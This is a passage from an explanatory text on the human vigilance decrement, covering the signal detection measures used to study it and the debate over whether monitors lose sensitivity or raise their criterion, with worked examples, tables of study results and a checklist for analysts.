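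Norman Mackworth's stepping clock was a successive task with 60 events a minute, yet Jane Mackworth found no loss of sensitivity on it. This does not contradict Parasuraman, who claimed only that a loss was possible under these conditions. But a designer whose task meets both conditions cannot be sure that sensitivity will fall.

Later work suggested that the effect of event rate is gradual, with no sharp boundary at 24 events a minute. See describes a 1987 experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues in which participants watched pairs of bars on a screen for an increase in the height of one bar (the simultaneous task) or both (the successive task), at 6, 12, 24 or 48 events a minute. Correct detections dropped in the successive task when the rate reached 24, but did not drop in the simultaneous task until it reached 48. Because these figures cover only correct detections, they do not show how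 much of the drop was a loss of sensitivity.

Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang had already published a direct counterexample to Parasuraman's rule in 1983. They showed observers a series of blurred digits and asked them to report every zero. Researchers class this as a simultaneous task because each image contains all the information needed to recognise the digit. Sensitivity still fell during the watch.

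### The meta-analysis of 1995

A 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember examined sensitivity loss in 42 studies of adults published between 1980 and 1992. In the vast majority of the studies' 138 experimental conditions, sensitivity was lower at the end of the watch than at the start. See and colleagues concluded that such losses were much more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

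Where possible, they subtracted each condition's sensitivity in the last period from its sensitivity in the first. They then divided the difference by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time, a measure of how much the results varied for reasons other than time on watch. For example, if d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.2 and the square root of the error is 0.42, the effect size is 0.71.

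The average effect size was also 0.71, but that does not mean d′ fell by 0.71 or by 71 per cent. When the same people are tested in every period, the error term leaves out stable differences between them, so even a modest loss can give a large effect size if most people show it. The average is therefore compatible with Swets's figure of 20 per cent. The meta-analysis conflicts with his claim that losses of sensitivity are unlikely, but not with his finding that the criterion usually rises, because it did not measure the criterion.

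The meta-analysis added the distinction between sensory and cognitive tasks to Parasuraman's classification. A sensory task involves a physical change, such as a brighter light, while a cognitive task uses symbols, such as letters or digits. The table gives the mean effect size for each combination, with the number of conditions in brackets. The figures are those that Klein and Feltmate reprint.

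| Kind of task | Mean effect at low event rates | Mean effect at high event rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, simultaneous | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
| Sensory, successive | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |
| Cognitive, simultaneous | 0.00 (1 condition) | 0.47 (30 conditions) |
| Cognitive, successive | 0.78 (3 conditions) | 0.76 (5 conditions) |

The conditions in the table add up to 136, not 138, and their average, weighted by the number of conditions, is 0.64, not 0.71. Two missing conditions could account for the gap between the averages only if their effect sizes averaged about 5.5, far larger than any in the table. The published average may have used different weights, such as the number of participants, or one of the figures may be a misprint. These discrepancies don't much affect the comparisons below, but small differences between the averages mean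 little.

Sensitivity falls only slightly more in successive tasks with a high event rate than in other tasks. The average effect size is 0.72 across the 50 conditions of the first kind and 0.59 across the other 86. If Parasuraman's rule were correct, sensitivity would fall in the first group and hardly at all in the second.

The largest effect in the table, 0.91, is for simultaneous sensory tasks with a low event rate, where the rule predicts no loss. That average covers only seven conditions, which may come from two or three laboratories, since the 42 studies supplied about three conditions each. The 30 simultaneous sensory conditions with a high event rate are better evidence against the rule, because their average of 0.74 is as large as the average for successive tasks.

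The rule fits successive sensory tasks better, with an average effect of 0.38 at low event rates and 0.72 at high ones. In the meta-analysis's regression, the predicted effect for these tasks also rose with event rate, from nearly zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous tasks with symbols, it rose from nearly zero to about 0.5. For the other two kinds of task, it declined slightly as event rate increased, but very few of the conditions compared had low event rates.

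The event rate therefore helps predict a loss of sensitivity in some tasks, but only if the designer has classified the task correctly, which can be difficult. An airport screener compares each bag with remembered images of weapons, which makes the task successive, but the whole weapon may be visible in the image, as the digit was in the experiment with blurred zeros. The stimulus is also hard to classify, because a gun on an X-ray is not a symbol, but recognising one takes more than noticing a change in brightness.

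Critics later argued that very low false-alarm rates produced many of these apparent losses of sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues defend the meta-analysis and say it robustly demonstrates a loss in some contexts. The disagreement continues, and in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a continuous monitoring task and reported a result much like Broadbent and Gregory's.

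### Predictions for three monitoring jobs

The predictions in this table extrapolate from laboratory tasks to invented jobs. Judi See, who led the meta-analysis, writes in a later white paper, *Developing a Predictive Model for Vigilance Performance*, that nobody has established a way to predict performance from a planned design. Practitioners can predict the general effect of one feature at a time but are less able to say how several features will combine.

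| Job | Kind of task | Sensitivity, by Parasuraman's rule | Mean effect size in the 1995 table | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard who watches a fence at night | Successive, low event rate, sensory | No fall | 0.38 (15 conditions) | Large rise |
| Inspector who checks the colour of 60 bottles a minute | Successive, high event rate, sensory | Fall possible | 0.72 (45 conditions) | Rise |
| Technician who checks 30 heart-rate readings a minute against printed limits | Simultaneous, high event rate, cognitive | No fall | 0.47 (30 conditions) | Rise, with little effect on hits |

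**The guard.** See classifies sentry duty as a successive task because the guard compares what he sees with remembered images of how an intruder might look. Suppose something worth a second look, such as an animal or a moving branch, appears every few minutes. At such a low event rate, his sensitivity should fall little, if at all. But See notes that sentries may work six-hour watches for weeks without a real signal, so he should become reluctant to report a doubtful shape. This prediction goes well beyond the evidence, since no experiment can estimate a hit rate from a watch without signals. See also expects performance to suffer because natural events come at irregular times, so the guard cannot safely rest between them.

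**The inspector** has to notice glass that is slightly too dark, judging each bottle against her memory of the right colour. The prediction for her is the most reliable of the three, because it rests on the largest group of conditions in the table and agrees with both Parasuraman's rule and the regression. Her sensitivity will probably fall, and her criterion will probably rise if faults are rarer than she expected. Both changes reduce hits, so the loss in hits could be greater than the eight percentage points calculated earlier for a 20 per cent fall in d′. Her false-alarm rate may hardly change, because lower sensitivity raises it and a higher criterion lowers it.

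The designer might put a sample bottle beside the belt so the inspector no longer has to remember the colour. Parasuraman's second experiment suggests this would prevent the loss of sensitivity. The meta-analysis suggests it might make no difference, because simultaneous sensory tasks with a high event rate had an average effect of 0.74. A trial on one production line would be a better guide than either study.

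**The technician** sees each patient's limit printed beside the current reading, so she does not need to remember it. The rule therefore predicts no loss of sensitivity. The table gives a moderate effect, but the research on symbols includes tasks with hard-to-read digits, such as the blurred zeros, and her digits are clear. If her d′ started at 5 with a neutral criterion, a 20 per cent loss in d′ would lower her hit rate only from 99.4 to 97.7 per cent. A somewhat higher criterion would also cause few extra misses, because hardly any readings are doubtful. Neither change would explain many misses. If she misses a heart rate of 38 printed next to a limit of 50, she was probably not looking at it, and the classification of tasks makes no prediction about such lapses.

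## Checking whether a measured change is an artefact

Suppose the designer of the bottle-inspection job runs a trial and the inspector's d′ falls, as expected from Parasuraman's rule. The apparent fall could still be due to a rise in the criterion alone. This can happen when a monitor makes hardly any false alarms, as in many vigilance tasks.

### How a higher criterion can look like lower sensitivity

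A monitor who becomes more reluctant to report should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. But if she was making no false alarms to begin with, their number cannot fall (a floor effect), so only her hits decline. Under the usual formulas, a drop in hits with no change in false alarms counts as a loss of sensitivity.

In an invented example, a monitor's d′ is 3.7 throughout the watch and only her criterion rises. Each period contains 200 non-signals. Her true false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, so the most likely number of false alarms is zero in both periods (the probability is 67 per cent early in the watch and 90 per cent late). For simplicity, the analyst knows the hit rates exactly. He applies the correction described earlier, adding 0.5 to the false alarms and 1 to the non-signals. If there are no false alarms in either period, the estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5/201,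 or about 0.0025, in both.

| | True value, early | True value, late | Estimate, early | Estimate, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.794 | 0.659 | 0.794 | 0.659 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| d′ | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.63 | 3.22 |
| c | 1.03 | 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| β | 45 | 206 | 37 | 47 |

The estimated d′ falls by 0.41, or 11 per cent, although the monitor can tell signals from non-signals as well as before. The estimated criterion rises by 0.21, half the true rise of 0.41. Both errors follow from the formulas, because when z(F) does not change, d′ falls by the whole drop in z(H) and c rises by half of it.

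Suppose that a second monitor's false-alarm rate stays at 1 in 500 while her d′ really falls from 3.7 to 3.29. Her hit rate would also drop from 79.4 to 65.9 per cent, and she would most likely make no false alarms in either period. The two monitors would then leave the same record, so no formula could distinguish them.

Averaging d′ over many watches does not solve the problem. The first monitor would sometimes make a false alarm or two, but her average d′ would still fall by about 0.31. The analyst would do better to add up the counts from all the watches and then calculate d′ once for each period. In ten watches she would typically make four false alarms early and one late, out of 2,000 non-signals in each period, and her estimated d′ would fall only from 3.66 to 3.58.

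A floor effect in the false-alarm rate does not explain every loss of sensitivity. In Jane Mackworth's experiment with the continuous clock, the rate was high enough to fall further but did not.

### The animal-word experiment

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that a floor on false alarms undermines the evidence for a loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks. As Klein and Feltmate summarise the argument, many of these tasks are too short or too easy to produce enough false alarms, so a conservative shift cannot reduce both hits and false alarms, as it should. Thomson and his colleagues concluded that the idea that the decrement is mainly a loss of sensitivity "has little basis in empirical fact".

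They tested the argument with an online experiment in which people watched a series of words and responded to every four-legged animal, such as "cougar" or "llama". Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), who later repeated the experiment in a laboratory, describe the design in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*. Each word appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a cross for 1,100 milliseconds. The task took about 12 minutes and had five periods of 100 words. In the standard version, each period contained 10 signals and 90 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "phone". The other version replaced 10 of the unrelated words with lures, which are non-signals that resemble signals. Here the lures were animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". Claypoole and colleagues give the size of the online sample as 133 in one table and 113 in another.

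Lures help because people report them fairly often, which leaves room for the false-alarm rate to fall. Suppose the first monitor in the example also saw lures only 1.5 standard deviations from the signals. With the same rise in her criterion, she would report about 25 per cent of the lures early in the watch and 14 per cent late. A loss of sensitivity alone would not have made her report fewer lures.

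When Thomson and his colleagues counted all the non-signals, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups and the criterion rose. When they compared the signals only with the lures, the criterion still rose, but sensitivity did not fall.

The experiment is good evidence that a change in the criterion can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, but weaker evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Each person saw only 10 signals and 10 lures per period, so individual rates could change only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers might have missed a small loss.

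The laboratory version had 130 students, 67 in the standard group and 63 in the group with lures. They worked in private cubicles without their phones or watches. As in the online experiment, hits and false alarms fell and the criterion rose, although hits in the group with lures partly recovered after the third period. Sensitivity did not fall on any measure, and it rose on d′ and on A′, an alternative measure described below.

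Claypoole and colleagues say in their abstract that their A′ results matched those of the online experiment. But in the full article they report that A′ rose when calculated from the whole set of non-signals, whereas Thomson and colleagues had found a fall. Learning might explain the rise, because the published procedure does not include a practice session and participants may have improved at the task during the watch. That improvement could also have hidden a loss of sensitivity.

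### The objections to the experiment

Fraulini and colleagues, the same five researchers, had criticised Thomson and his colleagues in a commentary a year earlier. Some of their objections are sound, but they do not show that sensitivity fell on this task.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate for lures give the distance between the lure and signal curves in the ordinary way, because participants had only one decision to make, whether to respond, and needed only one cut-off for it. One objection is that lures add a third curve between those for unrelated words and signals, so there are three distances to measure and two possible cut-offs, one on either side of the lure curve. This is true of the stimuli, and it does narrow the conclusion. People might still find it just as easy to tell a llama from a lobster while becoming worse at telling a llama from a phone, although it is hard to see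 why that would happen.

Fraulini and colleagues add that the many unrelated words would use up the mental resources people need to tell signals from lures. This objection relies on resource theory, which holds that sustained attention drains a limited mental capacity faster than a person can restore it. If the unrelated words had this effect, people should have become worse at telling signals from lures. Neither experiment found that they did, which is a problem for resource theory on this task.

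Another complaint is that Thomson and his colleagues ignored expectancy theory and misread Craig's work on probability matching. Expectancy theory, which James Deese proposed in 1955, holds that people judge how likely a signal is from what they have seen so far. Leaving it out was a real omission, but it does not help the case for a loss of sensitivity. The theory explains why the criterion would rise, which is the change Thomson and his colleagues believed they had found.

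The commentary is more convincing about low counts, which distort measures of bias as well as sensitivity. In the worked example, the estimated rise in c was only half the true rise. A researcher who dismisses a fall in d′ because of too few false alarms cannot trust the size of the change in c from the same data. Fraulini and colleagues are right that a low false-alarm rate is not enough to rule out a loss of sensitivity, but data with so few false alarms cannot establish a loss either, so their best evidence has to come from studies with plenty of them.

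They also object that participants chose where to take the online test and who was with them. This objection matters less now that their own laboratory version has produced much the same pattern of hits and false alarms.

Finally, they doubt that a result with words applies to sensory tasks, which supply most of the evidence on sensitivity and bias. This is a fair limit on the experiment, but tasks with symbols can also produce false evidence of a loss of sensitivity. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, gives the example of deciding whether one digit in a pair is odd and the other even. Anyone who sees the digits clearly and has time to think is unlikely to confuse the two kinds of pair, so the errors are probably guesses or slips. The formula for d′ assumes that errors come from overlapping distributions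 of signal and noise, so an apparent loss on such a task may be spurious. Some of the losses on symbolic tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis may be spurious for the same reason.

### A′ and the simulations of 2021

Vigilance researchers often measure sensitivity with A′ (pronounced "A prime"), which estimates the area under the ROC curve from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. When hits are at least as frequent as false alarms, the formula is:

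A′ = ½ + [(H − F)(1 + H − F)] / [4H(1 − F)]

An A′ of 0.5 means the monitor is guessing, and 1 means perfect performance. Gyles and colleagues point out that A′ has parametric assumptions of its own, although many researchers, including Fraulini and colleagues, describe it as non-parametric because its formula does not involve normal curves of equal width.

When there are no false alarms (F = 0), an analyst can calculate A′ without any correction, but the formula reduces to 0.75 + H/4. A′ is then the hit rate on a different scale, so it falls whenever hits fall, whatever the cause.

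Larger samples do not solve this problem. In the worked example, even when both measures are calculated from the true false-alarm rates, A′ falls from 0.948 to 0.915 while d′ stays at 3.7.

According to Klein and Feltmate, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles ran simulations in 2021 that varied the criterion at three levels of true d′. At each level, A′ fell as the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, although the simulated observers had lost no sensitivity.

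They also tested A_z, the area under the ROC curve when both distributions are normal. If the distributions are equally wide, A_z is d′ on another scale. They estimated A_z with the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 and 1 as in the worked example, and with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which analyses all the participants together and pulls extreme individual results towards the rest of the group. Both estimates performed well when false alarms were close to zero.

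This seems to conflict with the worked example, where the log-linear correction produced a false drop in d′. Much of the difference may come from the scale. A_z cannot exceed 1, so differences between high values of d′ become very small in A_z. The drop in d′ from 3.63 to 3.22 becomes a drop in A_z from 0.995 to 0.989, which would hardly be visible on a graph. A′ falls by more than five times as much as A_z. Increasing the number of non-signals also reduces the error from the correction, but not the error in A′.

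Corrected d′ and A_z are therefore better choices than A′, but they cannot supply information missing from the counts, and neither can the Bayesian estimate. If a monitor makes no false alarms in either period, the Bayesian estimate of any change in her false-alarm rate depends on the other participants' data and the analyst's prior assumptions.

In an earlier experiment, Klein, Feltmate and a colleague found a significant decline in sensitivity, with A′ falling from about 0.905 to 0.886. Klein and Feltmate now call that decline "putative". They have reason to be cautious about A′, because a change of criterion alone lowered it by more than that in the worked example.

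A′ can also hide a loss of sensitivity, because it rises when people move from a lenient criterion towards a neutral one, even if their sensitivity has not changed. Participants in the animal-word experiments may have been lenient towards the lures at first, so a steady A′ does not prove that their sensitivity stayed the same. However, Thomson and his colleagues also calculated d′ for the lures, and it was fairly stable.

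### Balakrishnan's challenge to the criterion

In 1998 the psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan questioned the other half of the usual account, that monitors become more reluctant to report. Nearly all the evidence for this came from β, which he argued misleads researchers about bias. He objected not only that β changes when sensitivity changes, but also doubted that the criterion moves at all.

His test used confidence ratings. In signal detection theory, a reluctant monitor says no to some events even though evidence of that strength is more common among signals than among non-signals. Late in the watch, Ann's cut-off is 0.86 standard deviations above the halfway point, and about 24 per cent of signals and 9 per cent of non-signals fall between the two. If she rated her confidence, she should answer "no, but unsure" to most of these events, and so give that answer to a larger share of signals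 than of non-signals.

Balakrishnan did not find this pattern, even when signals were rare and the watch was long. He suggested instead that rare signals might change the relative widths of the two curves, or the rule people use to decide when they have seen enough to answer.

Mueller and Weidemann replied in *Decision noise* (2008) that people cannot keep their cut-offs perfectly constant. If Ann's boundary between "sure" and "unsure" varies from one event to the next, she will sometimes answer "no, but unsure" to obvious non-signals. These extra answers can hide the surplus of signals that the test looks for, even if her criterion has risen. Balakrishnan and MacDonald then made a similar case from response times, which they thought this explanation did not affect. Weidemann and Mueller answered that noise in response times could hide a shift in the same way.

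The replies show that Balakrishnan's results are compatible with a rise in the criterion, but they don't establish that a rise took place. The theory remains unsettled, though this matters less to someone who runs a monitoring operation. Ann still makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms late in the watch, and her supervisor can see from the counts whether a remedy has reversed these declines.

The dispute is still a good reason not to rely on β, and so is the floor. In the worked example, the true β rises from 45 to 206, but the estimate rises only from 37 to 47.

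### A checklist for an apparent loss of sensitivity

1. **Report the raw counts.** For each person and period, give the number of false alarms and non-signals before any correction. If most people made no false alarms, the data cannot separate bias from sensitivity. Adding up one person's counts over several watches may solve the problem, provided the task stayed the same.

2. **Give false alarms room to fall.** The organisation can plant harder non-signals, such as harmless objects shaped like knives in baggage screening. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 25 to 14 per cent in reports of lures, it would need about 195 lures in each period. Confidence ratings can also help, because the analyst can count doubtful "no" answers as reports.

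3. **Compare estimators.** Suppose the monitor in the worked example makes one false alarm early and none late. Her d′ falls by 0.04 with the log-linear correction, but by 0.18 if the analyst only replaces the zero with half a false alarm. Such a difference is a warning that the correction is driving the result. Agreement is less informative, because if both counts are zero, any correction that treats the two periods alike gives the same fall. The choice of model matters too: *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* traces an apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a misspecified model.

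4. **Simulate a monitor whose criterion alone changes.** The analyst keeps d′ at its early value and raises the cut-off until the expected hit rate matches the late one. He then draws random hits and false alarms for both periods, using the real numbers of signals and non-signals, and calculates d′ exactly as he did for the real data. (In Excel, BINOM.INV with RAND() gives each count.) A few thousand repetitions show how large a fall in d′ the criterion can produce by itself. In the worked example, about 61 per cent of watches would have no false alarms in either period, and each of those would show the full false drop of 0.41. Since the early d′ is uncertain, the analyst should repeat the simulation with several values. He should also simulate a real loss, to find out whether his data could have revealed one.

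The second step makes the non-signals harder, so the task may no longer resemble the job. In the laboratory experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, people who saw lures detected fewer signals and responded more slowly than the standard group. They also rated the task as more frustrating (39 against 29 on a scale from 0 to 100), but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

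Jerison's objection to changing the task applies here too. He also argued, in a passage Klein and Feltmate quote, that the scarcity of false alarms was a sign that signal detection theory might be the wrong theory of vigilance.

An organisation can limit this drawback by using lures only in separate test sessions and planting the same few signals in both the test sessions and ordinary watches. If hits on the planted signals decline by a similar amount in both, the cause found in the test sessions is more likely to explain the decline on ordinary watches too. If hits decline only on ordinary watches, the lures have probably changed the task too much for the test to be useful.

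## Separating lapses of attention from bias and sensitivity

An analyst can misread even a record with many false alarms if the monitor was not attending to some of the events. Suppose a third bag screener, Cara, starts her watch like Ann and Ben, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Late in the watch, her attention lapses for 18.75 per cent of the bags, and she lets all of those through. She judges the other bags exactly as before.

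Her hit rate is then 0.8125 × 0.80 = 0.65, and her false-alarm rate is 0.8125 × 0.05 = 0.041. The usual formulas give a d′ of 2.13, down from 2.49, and a c of 0.68, up from 0.40. Cara was just as good at recognising weapons in the bags she looked at, and just as willing to report them, but a supervisor would conclude from these figures that both had declined.

### Two rates and four possible causes

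Cara's reports depend on her sensitivity, her criterion, her lapse rate (the share of events on which she is not attending to the task) and her guess rate (the probability that she reports a signal during a lapse). The hit rate and the false-alarm rate give only two equations for these four unknowns. If she reports nothing during lapses, each row of the table would produce her late record exactly.

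| Lapse rate | d′ on attended events | c on attended events |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.13 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 2.28 | 0.55 |
| 18.75% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 3.04 | 0.05 |

An analyst who assumes no lapses will find that Cara got worse, while one who assumes a 30 per cent lapse rate will find that she became much better at recognising weapons and lost nearly all her reluctance to report them.

The two rates can still rule out some explanations. A guess does not depend on what is in the bag, so a change in the guess rate alone would lower the hit and false-alarm rates by the same number of percentage points. Cara's hit rate fell by 15 points and her false-alarm rate by less than one, so a change in guessing cannot be the main cause.

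A forced-choice task removes the effect of the criterion, but it does not separate lapses of attention from lower sensitivity. An observer who is not attending has to guess, and with two alternatives she will be right half the time, so more lapses reduce the number of correct choices, just as lower sensitivity would. This weakens the forced-choice result that Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported in 1963.

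Lapses are a less convincing explanation of Jane Mackworth's later experiment with the continuous clock, where hits fell from 70 to 44 per cent and false alarms stayed at 1.4 per cent. If participants had stopped responding during lapses, false alarms would have dropped to about 0.9 per cent. Lapses alone would fit these results only if, by the end, participants were off the task about 38 per cent of the time and reported pauses on 1.4 per cent of the intervals they ignored, the same false alarm rate as when they were paying attention. That would be quite a coincidence, so some loss of sensitivity seems more likely.

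Researchers still often rely on the two rates. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell sharply over 18 minutes in the control group and less in a group that received feedback. Values of d′ and c cannot show whether the feedback protected people's sensitivity or stopped them from daydreaming.

### How to read a psychometric function

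The psychometric function relates the probability of a report to the strength of the stimulus, so estimating it requires events of many strengths instead of two kinds. In one common task, two dots appear on a screen and the observer reports any gap wider than a set standard. Observers rarely report very narrow gaps and nearly always report very wide ones, and the curve rises in an S shape between these extremes.

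In simplified notation, the formula that Gyles and colleagues use is:

P(report) = (1 − λ) × Φ[(x − k)/σ] + λ × g

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, such as the width of the gap, and k is the observer's cut-off on the same scale. The standard deviation of the random error in her judgements is σ, the lapse rate is λ and the guess rate is g. The function Φ, the inverse of z, converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. The first term covers the events she attends to, and the second covers lapses, when the width of the gap makes no difference.

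The next table gives an invented example in which the observer should report gaps wider than 10 mm. At the start of the watch, her cut-off is 10.5 mm, the standard deviation of her error is 1 mm and she never lapses. Each of the other columns changes only what is named in its heading.

| Gap | Start of the watch | Cut-off up to 11 mm | Error up to 1.5 mm | Lapses 15%, no guesses | Lapses 15%, guess rate 20% |
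|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 9 mm | 7% | 2% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 10 mm | 31% | 16% | 37% | 26% | 29% |
| 11 mm | 69% | 50% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| 12 mm | 93% | 84% | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| 14 mm | 100% | 100% | 99% | 85% | 88% |

The analyst measures the criterion by the curve's horizontal position, which is the gap width that the observer reports half the time when she is attending. It starts at 10.5 mm. When her criterion rises to 11 mm, the whole curve moves 0.5 mm to the right, so she reports fewer gaps of medium width but still reports all the widest ones.

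The slope measures sensitivity. When the error, σ, grows from 1 mm to 1.5 mm, the curve flattens, with more reports of 9 mm gaps and fewer of 12 mm gaps. The d′ for telling a 9 mm gap from an 11 mm gap is the 2 mm difference divided by σ, so it falls from 2.0 to 1.33.

The limits at the two ends of the curve reflect lapses and guesses. An observer whose attention is elsewhere will miss even a 14 mm gap unless she guesses correctly. If the lapse rate is λ and the guess rate is g, the lower limit is λg and the upper limit is 1 − λ + λg, so they differ by 1 − λ. In the last column the limits are 0.03 and 0.88, which differ by 0.85, so the lapse rate is 0.15 and the guess rate is 0.03/0.15 = 0.20.

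Results for 12 mm gaps alone would hardly distinguish the changes, because the observer reports between 79 and 84 per cent of these gaps in every column after the first. At 14 mm, only lapses cause many misses. If an analyst leaves lapses out of the formula, the curve has to reach 100 per cent. It can then fit the missed 14 mm gaps only by becoming flatter, so the analyst will find a loss of sensitivity that never happened.

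### The data a curve needs

The analyst needs events at several strengths, from ones an observer who is paying attention would never report to ones she would never miss. Experimenters usually choose a fixed set of strengths and present them repeatedly in random order, a procedure called the method of constant stimuli.

The lapse rate takes the most data to estimate because misses of obvious signals are rare. Detecting a rise in lapses from 5 to 20 per cent takes about 72 obvious signals in each period, by the formula used earlier for comparing two proportions. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent takes about 2,200 in each period.

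No individual provides that much data in a short experiment. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2020) explain that signals are too rare and blocks too brief to fit a separate curve for each person, so they combined everyone's data in a hierarchical Bayesian model. The results describe groups better than individuals, and a supervisor could not use the same method to learn about one screener from one shift.

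### Estimating one monitor's lapses with obvious signals

A workplace can estimate a monitor's lapse rate without fitting a whole curve by planting signals that no one paying attention would miss. If an airport inserts 80 images of large knives in plain view late in Cara's watches and she misses 15, her estimated lapse rate is 15/80, or 18.75 per cent.

The analyst can then correct her other results for lapses. If she reports nothing during lapses, he divides her hit and false-alarm rates by 1 − λ, which gives 0.65/0.8125 = 0.80 and 0.041/0.8125 = 0.05, the same as at the start of the watch. If she sometimes guesses during a lapse, reporting a weapon with probability g, he subtracts λg from each rate before dividing. He can estimate λg from how often she reports a weapon when shown something nobody would mistake for one, such as an empty tray.

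With only eighty planted signals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Cara's lapse rate runs from about 12 to 29 per cent. Even if her other two rates were exact, the corrected d′ could be anywhere from 2.3 to 2.9. We can conclude that she lapses often, but we can't rule out a small loss of sensitivity.

The obvious signals must also be easy to recognise without attracting attention. A flashing red knife, for example, might end the lapse it was meant to detect, and the estimated lapse rate would then be too low.

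### The dot experiments and the evidence for a loss of sensitivity

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the method to 99 young adults who did the dot task for 20 minutes. Between the first four minutes and the last four, the criterion rose, lapses became more frequent and sensitivity fell.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the first two changes. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity has become weaker.

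Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted the same kind of curve to existing data from 553 people who took the ANTI-Vea, a test that mixes three tasks. On most trials participants report which way the central arrow points, but they press a different key if it is slightly too high or too low. On other trials they stop a countdown as fast as they can. *The ANTI-Vea-UGR Platform* reports that both hits and false alarms in detecting displaced arrows decrease over time.

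In the reanalysis, the criterion and the lapse rate changed, but sensitivity did not. According to Klein and Feltmate, an earlier analysis of the same large data set had found a highly significant fall in A′. The apparent loss of sensitivity in A′ showed up as lapses in the curves.

Román-Caballero and his colleagues suggested that the loss in the dot task came from memory. Participants had to remember the standard gap, and as that memory faded, their judgements would become less consistent even if they saw the dots as clearly as before. In a workplace, that would still be a real loss. The explanation fits Parasuraman's rule, since judging a gap against a remembered standard is a successive task.

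The dot task soon gave different results. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) reports two online experiments using the task, one with 102 people and the other with 192. Researchers usually call evidence for a change decisive when its Bayes factor is above 100, meaning that the data are more than 100 times as probable if there was a change as if there was none. The experiments found decisive evidence for a higher criterion, more lapses and fewer reports during lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity.

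Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) studied 129 people in an early report on the online task, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*. They described the evidence for lower sensitivity as "anecdotal", the weakest category. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) then ran a preregistered replication, fixing their plan before they collected the data. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, they attribute the largest part of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

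The best evidence against a loss of sensitivity comes from the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 participants. The researchers hid the dots in moving visual noise and showed 40 pairs a minute because earlier work suggested that these conditions would reduce sensitivity. They still found decisive evidence that sensitivity had not fallen, which fits their finding that a misspecified model had produced the apparent loss in an earlier study.

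Participants in the preprint's experiment also had to remember a standard, and the event rate was well above Parasuraman's threshold of 24 events a minute, so the memory explanation would have predicted a loss of sensitivity here too. The result reduces how much Parasuraman's rule is needed to explain, though it does not refute the rule.

The preprint *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* reports a similar result from a different task. Participants judged whether a dot's position came from a narrow or a wide range around the middle of the screen. They needed two cut-offs, one on each side, and reported dots that fell outside them. Detections dropped over time. In the model, a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in guessing accounted for the drop.

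| Study | Task | People | Criterion | Lapse rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani, 2021 | Dots, 20 minutes | 99 | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2023 | Displaced arrows | 553 | Changed | Changed | No change found |
| Gyles and colleagues, 2023 | Dots, online | 102 and 192 | Rose | Rose | No strong evidence either way |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | Dots in noise, 40 a minute | 356 | Rose | Rose | Did not fall |
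| *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement* | Dot position, two cut-offs | Not compared | Rose | Lapses contributed | Not among the causes |

These studies are not fully independent. McCarley and Yamani worked on most of the dot experiments, which used similar tasks and models, so an error in a shared assumption could affect several results. The reanalysis by Román-Caballero and his colleagues is valuable partly because it came from another group and used a different task.

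### The numerical monitoring task

Gyles and colleagues then tested the method on a task where poor eyesight or an unclear display should hardly matter. They asked participants to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four three-digit numbers, and participants pressed the space bar if the set seemed to come from an attack. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. A participant who used only one number could reach a d′ of at most 1.0, while one who averaged all four perfectly could reach 2.0.

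The watch lasted 12 minutes and 20 per cent of the displays were signals. (The manuscript once gives the pace as 40 trials per second, evidently a slip for 40 per minute.) Two hundred people took part online, and the researchers analysed the results of 180. They compared the first four minutes with the last four. The Bayes factors in the table measure the evidence for a change between these periods, so a value below 1 is evidence against a change.

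| Quantity | First 4 minutes | Last 4 minutes | Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, relative to 500 | −1.39 | −1.44 | 0.11 |
| Error in estimating the average | 8.71 | 7.96 | 6.0 |
| Lapse rate | 5% | 7% | 28 |
| Guess rate | 70% | 56% | 3.2 |

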